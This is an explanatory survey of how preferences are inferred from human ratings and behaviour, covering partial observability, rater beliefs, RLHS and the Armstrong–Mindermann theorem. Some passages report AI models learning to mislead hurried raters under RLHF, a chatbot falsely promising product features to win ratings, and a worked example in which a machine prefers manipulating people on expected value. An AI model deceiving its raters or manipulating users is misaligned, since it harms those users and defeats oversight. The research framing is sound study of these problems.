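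An observer will never know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings leave no such ambiguity about the returns, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. How small the error in beliefs must be depends on the rater. In the example with the empty log, the rater gives a hidden failure a probability of 20 percent. An observer who assumes 25 percent infers that the failure has a value of −4.8 instead of −6, which is tolerable. But if the rater gives it a probability of only 1 percent, the empty log is worth −0.06 to them. An observer who assumes 2 percent then infers −3 for the failure, and one who assumes half a percent infers −12.

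The less a rater suspects a hidden failure, the less we can learn from their choices about how they would judge it. Raters may be suspicious if they know that part of the log is missing, but they have no reason to be if they overlooked a line in a complete log.

### What raters overlook on the screen

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) extends the setting of Lang and colleagues to evaluators who lack the time or capacity to assess everything an agent did. It treats whatever they miss as hidden from them. The accounting above works whatever the reason for the missing information, but the theorem also assumes that the same behavior always produces the same observation. This assumption may not hold for hurried raters, since two of them may take in different parts of the same log.

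*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) provides some evidence of such variation. It found that identical content in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbots, received ratings across the whole scale. The paper suggests that the aspect of quality that dominates a rating may depend on what is salient at the moment. Some of the spread could also come from people using the scale differently.

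A study of raters working under time limits gives clearer evidence that training can exploit what raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After standard RLHF, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on a question-answering task and 18.3 percent on a programming task, while the models got no better at either. The models are now old, but lack of time is a problem whenever answers take longer to check than raters have.

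de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used mouse tracking to follow raters as they read a prompt and two answers. The raters reread an answer in about half of the trials, most often the one they went on to choose, and rarely returned to the prompt. A rater who has forgotten one of the prompt's requirements is therefore unlikely to go back and find it. Rereading went with more agreement between raters and long reading times with less, though hard comparisons may simply take longer.

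Observers rarely have such records. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a typical dataset contains the prompts, the answers, the choices and often when people made them. It leaves out what raters had read beforehand, how long they had been working and whether they had taken a break. Recording more could help. In a study of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times and gaze contained information about the gap between two options that was missing from the choices alone.

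### Modeling what the rater believes

Lang and Forré's theory covers both hidden and overlooked behavior. They doubt that people form beliefs about entire sequences of states, as the earlier theory supposes, and assume instead that people think in terms of features. For a program, these might be whether it works, how simple it is, and whether it has a security flaw. Let $\lambda_i(\xi)$ be how much of feature $i$ the behavior $\xi$ really has, $\epsilon_i(o)$ how much of it the rater believes is there after seeing $o$, and $r_i$ how much the rater likes it. The true value and the rating are

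$$G(\xi)=\sum_i\lambda_i(\xi)\,r_i,\qquad G_{\text{rating}}(o)=\sum_i\epsilon_i(o)\,r_i$$

The same $r_i$ appears in both, so an observer who knows $\epsilon$ can learn $r$ from the ratings and then apply it to the true features. Suppose two identical working programs have the same security flaw. The rater notices it in one program and rates that program −2, but misses it in the other and rates that one 3. An observer who knows the rater missed the second flaw can subtract to find that the flaw is worth −5, so the second program is also worth −2. If the observer instead assumes that the rater saw both flaws, it can explain the different ratings only as noise.

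If the rater never spots a flaw, no rating contains any information about how much they dislike flaws, and a reward function that favors them fits equally well. Lang and Forré show that the ratings are sufficient if the true features of every possible behavior are a weighted sum of features that the rater believed they saw:

$$\lambda(\xi)=\sum_o Z_{\xi o}\,\epsilon(o)\quad\text{for some numbers }Z_{\xi o}$$

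In practice, the rater has to notice each important feature at least some of the time, and in varied enough combinations. The inference is still possible if the rater misses many flaws, as long as the observer knows which ones.

Nobody knows exactly which features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. An approximate belief model covers the true one if it can reproduce both the true values of all behavior and the ratings of all observations, for any preferences the rater could have. If the approximate model also leaves no ambiguity, any reward that fits the ratings in that model gives the correct values, even if the model's features differ from the rater's.

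One way to guarantee coverage is a linear translation from the model's features to the rater's. For example, a rater may think only of "security problems", while the model counts leaked passwords and injection flaws separately. Adding the two counts gives the rater's feature. But the same translation has to work for what the rater believes. If the rater notices leaked passwords but never injection flaws, the model has to predict that too.

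A model with more features is more likely to cover the true model, but it can also leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré give the example of a robot hand that moves on a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The rater sees the grid from below and can't tell which row anything is in. An observer who allows every possible reward could conclude that the rater likes a press in one arrangement and dislikes it in the mirror image, because the two always cancel in the rater's view. Assuming that mirror images are equally good removes this ambiguity.

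The theory has not been tested on people. Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to supply both the features and the rater's beliefs about them, which would require the model to predict what people overlook. Suppose a rater sees a flaw in a program but accepts it, perhaps because they plan to use the program only once. If the model predicts that the rater missed the flaw, the observer will again wrongly attribute the rater's judgment to ignorance.

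### Judging a sequence before it ends

Raters also have to imagine what happens next. Someone who compares two short clips of a chess game will prefer the one that leaves their side in a better position, even if neither side has won yet. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model the rater's score for a clip as the reward collected in it plus a guess about the future from the last state:

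$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

They call this the bootstrapped return. The rater's guess $V$ can be wrong. For example, a robot is on a grid with a treasure to its right. The rater wants it to reach the treasure quickly, and wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it goes left. An observer who assumes that the rater knows how the grid works infers that there is something valuable on the left. With the bootstrapped return, the observer can instead attribute the preference to $V$ and leave the treasure as the only reward.

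Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under three conditions. Some reward function must express what the rater wants in the long run. The rater must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the futures they imagine following it to those they imagine following the other. Those imagined futures must also settle into the same long-run pattern from any starting point. Then, in any pair of $r$ and $V$ that matches all the rater's preferences, $r$ expresses what the rater wants, however inaccurate $V$ is.

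If two clips end in the same state, $V(s_T)$ is the same for both and cancels, so the choice between them depends only on what happened in the clips. For example, an observer could show Alice one recording of a trip to the bakery and another of a trip to the fast-food place, both ending at her front door. Her choice between them would not depend on whether she had known about the way into the courtyard. Her own trips can't provide this kind of evidence, because she had to plan them.

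In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, two raters wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but only one believed the robot could leave one side of the grid and reappear on the other. Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from both. They needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips, or 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Larger differences in $V$ slowed learning considerably, and comparing clips with the same ending sped it up.

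The method works for a rater who leaves a wall out of their construal of the future, since that only changes $V$. But it assumes the rater correctly sees what happens within the clip. If a failure they care about happens in the clip without their knowing, the error can end up in $r$.

### Errors that more comparisons don't remove

The observer's picture can also be wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that never sees the true state, such as what a user is trying to do, and estimates it from the history with an imperfect model. Leaving out constants and some other factors, their bound on the error in the inferred reward is

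$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac dN}}_{\text{too few comparisons}}+\underbrace{\frac{TB\,\epsilon}{\rho\sqrt\zeta}}_{\text{wrong beliefs}}+\underbrace{r_{\max}\sqrt\zeta}_{\text{regularization}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of reward weights, $T$ the length of a sequence, $B$ the largest size of a step's features, $r_{\max}$ the largest size the weights can have, $\epsilon$ the average error in the learner's beliefs, and $\zeta$ a small correction that keeps the estimate stable. More comparisons shrink only the first term. With the recommended $\zeta$, the other two terms shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of $\epsilon$, so the learner has to cut its belief error to about a quarter to halve them.

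The formula is more useful for showing how the errors combine than for predicting their size. The factor $1/\rho$ grows exponentially with the length of the sequence and is already about 485 million for ten steps with rewards of at most 1.

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the rater judges by the best beliefs the history allows, so their theorem doesn't cover raters who overlook things. But the part of the proof about rewards depends only on the distance between the features the learner uses and those that drove the choice, so the same argument should apply to a learner that is wrong about what a rater believed. Collecting more choices from the same raters would not correct the learner's mistake.

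### Rating an answer after its consequences

A developer can also try to correct the rater's beliefs before asking for a rating, instead of modeling them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a shopping chatbot. A customer who wants a television with 8K resolution can't see the product details and has to ask the chatbot. If the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, a chatbot that falsely promises 8K gets a good rating. In *RLHS*, the rating comes only after a language model simulates what the customer would buy and how it would turn out. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised about the product, so false promises don't improve its rating.

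A larger language model played both the customer and the rater during training, with 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the resulting chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet, and rated the chatbot before and after learning how the purchase turned out. The measure of true utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

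| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings are almost the same, so a company that collected only those would see no reason to prefer either. Yet people who used the one trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. This is strong evidence that late ratings can be better than early ones when a purchase has a clear requirement and its outcome is soon known. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, because people tested the chatbots but didn't train them.

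Simulating consequences can reveal hidden or overlooked behavior, but only if the simulation includes the consequences of that behavior. Code with a security flaw that nobody exploits until next year would still get a good rating. An inaccurate simulator would also reward the wrong advice, even though the chatbot cannot influence the simulator.

In the study with people, participants found out whether a product met their requirement only if they bought it. A customer whom the chatbot had talked out of a suitable television would have had no reason to lower their rating because, like a walker who never tries an overlooked opening, they would not have found out what they had missed.

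## Why behavior alone cannot separate values from mistakes

In 2015 Paul Christiano posed the "easy goal inference problem", which makes inference easier by giving the observer unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable description of roughly what that person wants. Christiano thought the problem was wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

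An observer who only wants to imitate the person can use the table. To do better than the person, the observer has to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, so Christiano considers the model of mistakes the main issue. Predictive accuracy doesn't help in choosing that model, because many accounts of the person's mistakes can reproduce the table. A simple model of error may be enough for driving, but he doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

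One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that when a machine can't tell what someone prefers, it could protect their ability to choose for themselves. That would make a wrong guess less harmful, but it wouldn't solve the inference problem.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the table cannot settle the matter by itself. They describe a demonstrator by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots, and the observed policy is

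$$\dot\pi=p(R)$$

The noisy-rational model and planning well over a construal are two kinds of planner. The observer knows $\dot\pi$ perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it. But for every reward function, there is some planner that produces $\dot\pi$. The table shows three planner-reward pairs that fit any behavior, and what each implies about Alice's trips to the fast-food place.

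| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | She wants to take exactly the steps she takes |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | She hates every step and always picks the worst |
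| Ignores rewards and has the behavior built in | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

Sensible explanations also have opposites that fit the same behavior. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $-p(R)=p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R)=p(R)$. If Alice likes coffee and is fairly good at getting it, her behavior also fits someone who dislikes coffee and is equally good at getting what she dislikes.

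Watching Alice in new places would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Changing the dynamics can reduce some of the ordinary ambiguity in IRL, but not this kind.

A machine that acts on the wrong pair can have high regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest possible. For example, with a single choice between two options and rewards from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. Picking either option can lead to that regret, and tossing a coin can still lead to an average regret of 1.

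### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take any pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behavior. A program for this pair becomes a program for the behavior with one short extra instruction, which is to run $p$ on $R$. Another short instruction turns the behavior into the pair that ignores rewards:

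$$K(p_{\dot\pi},0)\;\le\;K(\dot\pi)+c_1\;\le\;K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$$

Here $p_{\dot\pi}$ is the planner with the behavior built in, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra instructions. No pair that fits the behavior, including the true one, can be much simpler than this absurd pair. Similar arguments apply to the other two pairs in the table. Reversing the signs of the true pair also takes only a short instruction, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

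However, explanations that are "about as simple" can differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. If reversing the signs took 20 bits, an observer with this prior would be nearly certain that Alice likes coffee. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. If "choose the worst" were a basic command and "choose the best" had to be built from it, the mirror image could be the shorter program. Alice's behavior gives the observer no reason to use one language rather than the other.

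The proof also doesn't establish how complex the true pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd pairs. They point out that biases are complicated in detail. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But much of that detail is already in the behavior, so any pair that fits the behavior has to include it, even an absurd one. Their better argument is that people disagree about which behavior is rational, both between cultures and within them. This suggests that dividing behavior into wants and mistakes requires choices that the behavior doesn't determine.

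*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that in physics, two theories that will always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. But two explanations of Alice's behavior can make the same predictions and still call for opposite kinds of help. A machine should bring her coffee under one explanation and keep coffee away from her under the other.

The ambiguity is especially dangerous if the machine can influence what people do. When people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, they may have wanted it, or the advertisement may have overridden what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may choose manipulation even if it assigns a low probability to people really wanting what it manipulates them into doing. Suppose that serving someone's original wants is worth 10 points. Manipulating them into pursuing something easy instead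 is worth 9.5 points if their original wants are their real ones, and 100 points if they really want the new pursuit. If the machine gives the latter a probability of 1 percent, the expected score from manipulation is $0.01\times100+0.99\times9.5=10.4$ points, so it chooses manipulation over the 10 points from serving the original wants.

### Good planning with false beliefs

An observer could assume that people plan well and can go wrong only in their beliefs, which would rule out planners that choose the worst action. A poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows that this assumption still isn't enough to separate values from mistakes. A player holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he has the other two tens, but he has been betting confidently. She can fold or call, and she calls.

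Perhaps she wants Bob's money and is going by the cards, since 989 of the 990 hands he could hold lose to hers. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. Let $q$ be the probability she gives to winning, and let $\theta$ be 1 if she wants to win and −1 if she wants to lose. If folding is worth 0 and the stake is 1 point, calling is worth

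$$\theta q-\theta(1-q)=\theta(2q-1)$$

Calling is worth 0.9 both to someone who wants to win and is 95 percent sure of winning, and to someone who wants to lose and is 95 percent sure of losing. At $\beta=1$, both call with probability 0.71, so even their random errors look the same. We can infer only the product of $\theta$ and $2q-1$ from the behavior, just as we could infer only the product of attention and importance in the robot-arm experiments.

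The same thing can happen with nearly any reward function and any amount of behavior. Suppose rewards depend only on the state an action leads to, and take any reward function that doesn't rate all states equally. Let $s^+$ be its best state and $s^-$ its worst, and give the demonstrator the beliefs

$$\tilde T(s^+\mid s,\dot\pi(s))=1,\qquad \tilde T(s^-\mid s,a)=1\ \text{ for every other action }a$$

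The demonstrator then believes that whatever they actually do leads to the best state and anything else leads to the worst. Under these beliefs, every step earns the highest possible reward, so their policy is optimal. Someone who takes the left road instead of the right might want coffee, sleep or a fight, because for each of these goals, some belief about where the roads lead would make left the best choice.

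These beliefs are ridiculous for anyone who has walked down the left road before. But to reject them, the observer has to assume that people notice where they have ended up and learn from it, which is very plausible.

### Assuming that people only leave things out

Construal theories exclude nearly all of these beliefs. In the original maze theory, a person can forget an obstacle but can't believe that one step to the left leads to a goal on the far side of the maze. The observer knows everything the person might have left out, and so can look for choices that none of those omissions could affect. If a cup of bakery coffee and a cup of fast-food coffee are in front of Alice, no forgotten door can explain which one she takes. If her beliefs were unrestricted, a mistake could explain any choice, since she might believe that either cup contained soup.

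Whether an observer can separate values from mistakes depends on which facts the observer thinks the demonstrator might overlook. Suppose the poker player might overlook Bob's confidence but gets everything else right. If she does consider it, she will expect to lose only if she thinks such betting is more than 989 times as likely when he has the two tens as when he doesn't. A confident bet is hardly ever such strong evidence, so the observer can conclude that she wants the money. But suppose she might also overlook how rare the two tens are. If she treats the two cases as equally likely to begin with, she will expect to lose as soon as Bob's betting looks slightly more like two tens than not. Psychologists have known for decades that people neglect base rates in this way, and once the observer allows for it, both explanations fit again.

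Many mistakes aren't omissions. The Lunar Lander players seemed to expect a slower game, and the diner who walked to a closed noodle shop may have believed it was open. It is therefore a substantial claim about people to say that they plan well on a picture that leaves out some items from a known list, and the claim can be true in one task and false in another.

The maze experiments support this claim for mazes, but they rest on the researchers' assumption that people who answered questions about obstacles were trying to answer correctly. Without that assumption, the answers are just more behavior, and the reverse of the true explanation fits them equally well. I see no reason to doubt the assumption here, but it came from the researchers' understanding of people, not from the answers.

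Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

### What economists fix in advance

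Economists have worked out which assumptions are enough to identify the unknowns in the noisy-rational model from behavior. Rawat and Rust count those unknowns. On a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves from each, behavior gives 300 independent choice probabilities, three per square, while the discount rate, rewards and transition function together have 40,001 unknowns.

Once the observer has chosen $\beta$, the choice probabilities give the differences between action values:

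$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

To get from these differences to rewards, economists usually treat the discount rate as known and assume that people's beliefs match what really tends to happen. They also fix the reward of one reference action in every state, such as doing nothing. This leaves 300 unknown rewards, the same as the number of choice probabilities. If $a_0$ is the reference action, the observer can find the value of every state by solving

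$$V(s)=R(s,a_0)-\frac1\beta\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s')$$

and then calculate the remaining rewards:

$$R(s,a)=V(s)+\frac1\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The choice of reference action looks like a technicality, but Rawat and Rust warn that it is far from harmless. Suppose someone goes out for coffee on 73 percent of sunny days and 27 percent of rainy ones. At $\beta=1$, going out is worth 1 point more than staying home in the sun and 1 point less in the rain. (Going out doesn't affect the weather, so the value of the future cancels.)

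| Assumed reward for staying home | Inferred reward for going out | Would an umbrella help? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in any weather | 1 in the sun, −1 in the rain | Yes, the person dislikes getting wet |
| 0 in the sun, 2 in the rain | 1 in any weather | No, the person likes being at home when it rains |

Both rows fit the behavior perfectly, but some predictions are the same under either one. If the person were given 1 point for going out in the rain, both rows predict that they would go half the time. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that this holds for important classes of predictions, so an observer may not need to identify the rewards completely.

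Some tasks have a natural reference action. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialized fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up a story, and for everything after that, to zero. This is reasonable if readers' alternatives are about equally attractive after every chapter. If they aren't, the inferred appeal of the chapters will be wrong.

The assumption about beliefs rules out people like Alice. Economists can drop it when they already know the reward, as with tennis players who want to win. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of YouTube comments that relaxes it. In that study's model, people decide how much to learn about the true state, given that learning has a cost, and the method infers this cost together with the rewards. The model allows for ignorance only in someone who has judged that learning more isn't worth the trouble. Alice may never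 have made such a judgment about the courtyard.

### Learning the planner from examples

In 2019 Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing one. They trained neural networks to imitate the planning of simulated demonstrators with various biases. One version learned from tasks with known rewards. Another started with a network that planned almost optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the behavior.

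Learning the planner led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but the networks could plan only approximately, which reduced accuracy more than learning the planner improved it. The researchers concluded that observers would need a middle ground between learning everything and assuming particular biases, at least for the foreseeable future. A more recent method by Schwarzer and colleagues avoids the approximate planner by predicting rewards directly from behavior.

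The theorem still applies to these methods. If the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, someone must have discovered or set them another way, such as by paying people to pursue a certain goal. Starting from a near-optimal planner assumes that people are closer to choosing the best action than the worst. Both are sensible normative assumptions, and they provide much of the information needed to separate values from mistakes before any learning begins.

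### Wants that refer to a person's own picture

Even a perfect planner's wants can be hard to express as a reward over true states of the world, because people care about things as they understand them, and their understanding may not match reality. This problem doesn't arise in the mazes, where the goal is a square that everyone can see. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what a machine should do for this person.

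*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) treats values as a function over outcomes, and an outcome as a set of completely specified possible worlds. For example, the outcome in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is the set of all worlds where the tower is in Rome. This works well for the Eiffel Tower, but for an outcome in which ghosts are happy, someone first has to decide which worlds count as having happy ghosts.

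The problem can also arise in ordinary cases. Suppose Alice likes a bakery partly for the building and partly because a family runs it. Her reward is $\theta_1f_1+\theta_2f_2$, where $f_1$ is 1 if she is in that building and $f_2$ is 1 if a family runs the business. Unknown to her, the family has sold the bakery to a chain and opened a new one across town. She thinks the old building still has both features and knows of no other family-run bakery, so her choices depend only on $\theta_1+\theta_2$. But the old building is now worth $\theta_1$ to her and the new bakery $\theta_2$. Even an observer who knows about the sale, and knows that she doesn't, can't tell from her trips which bakery she would prefer if she knew.

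Telling Alice about the sale would probably solve this, but some values never affect a choice. Wentworth points out that people care about the happiness of others they will never meet or influence. Their behavior can't show how much they care, even if they are perfectly rational.

Wentworth describes a dilemma for a machine meant to help someone. It will plan badly if it uses the person's picture of the world where that picture is wrong, but a more accurate picture may not contain the things the person values. One reply is that people already deal with discovering that something they value doesn't exist. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may decide that what mattered was honoring the dead, or may stop caring. A machine could try to learn how people would want their values translated into the more accurate picture, so that its designers wouldn't have to choose a method in advance. That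 seems right to me, though it makes the inference harder, because the machine must learn people's views about changing their minds as well as what they want.

Language models make everyday cases easier, since they can connect the word "bakery" with actual bakeries. But a machine may still extend a concept differently from the person in cases the person never thought about, and even a machine that understands what someone means may not act on it.

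A rough translation may not be good enough either. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) argues that an approximate value function is almost never safe to optimize, and that even a perfect model of human judgment would lead a machine to options that merely look good to people. The argument is too strong for limited tasks. The Google Maps model improved its recommendations even though some of its rewards, such as the one for a gated road, did not reflect what drivers wanted. The argument is more convincing for a machine that can search a vast range of options, because it is more likely to find the ones where the approximation fails.

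### Looking for preferences inside mental models

Armstrong responded to the theorem by looking for preferences in people's mental models as well as in their behavior. He starts with "partial preferences", which *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) describes as simple judgments that one thing is better than another, together with the mental model the person was using at the time. For example, someone might think they would rather be rich than poor, with everything else the same. Armstrong would collect many such comparisons, weight them, and combine them into one utility function.

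This would handle Alice's original problem well, because when she imagines the two places side by side, she prefers to be in the bakery whether or not she has found the way in. Armstrong accepts that treating such comparisons as her real preferences is a normative assumption, not a discovery about her brain.

Partial preferences can contradict each other. *Toy Model Piece 1: Partial Preferences Revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast. Going full circle implies that every city is nicer than itself, so no utility function can agree with all the comparisons. If each city is supposed to be 1 point nicer than the last, the utility function with the smallest squared error makes them all equally nice, which discards every comparison the person made.

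Finding the comparisons is harder than combining them. In the poker example, an observer who could read the player's thoughts as a computer program might see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's confidence, and so work out what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if a variable called "card estimate" really is an estimate based on the cards, and variables in the brain don't come with names. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless the observer could also translate a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases.

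*Some Comments* also objects that a system trained only to predict people will tend to describe them at a lower level than the one at which they have wants, perhaps in terms of cells instead of health. The level matters when circumstances change, because someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep a particular kind of body would not. The post expresses doubt that a system with so many hand-designed parts is the best approach, and concern that people give bad advice about how a machine should combine their preferences.

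A commenter replied that people learn the values of foreigners, whose brains also differ from theirs, and that a machine could do the same by asking about cases where its candidate interpretations disagree. The post's author answered that people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar cases. Questions can separate interpretations that behavior can't, but the answers may be contradictory, and research on asking about intentions suggests that asking may also change what the question was supposed to measure.

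Armstrong later worked on what he calls concept extrapolation. The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) describes this as extending a concept sensibly to different situations. Physicists had to extend the concept of mass when they discovered special relativity, and an image classifier has to extend "hot dog" when it sees a new combination of sausage and bread. Alice would have to extend "my favorite bakery" once she heard about the sale, and until then she may have no settled view about whether she means the building or the family.
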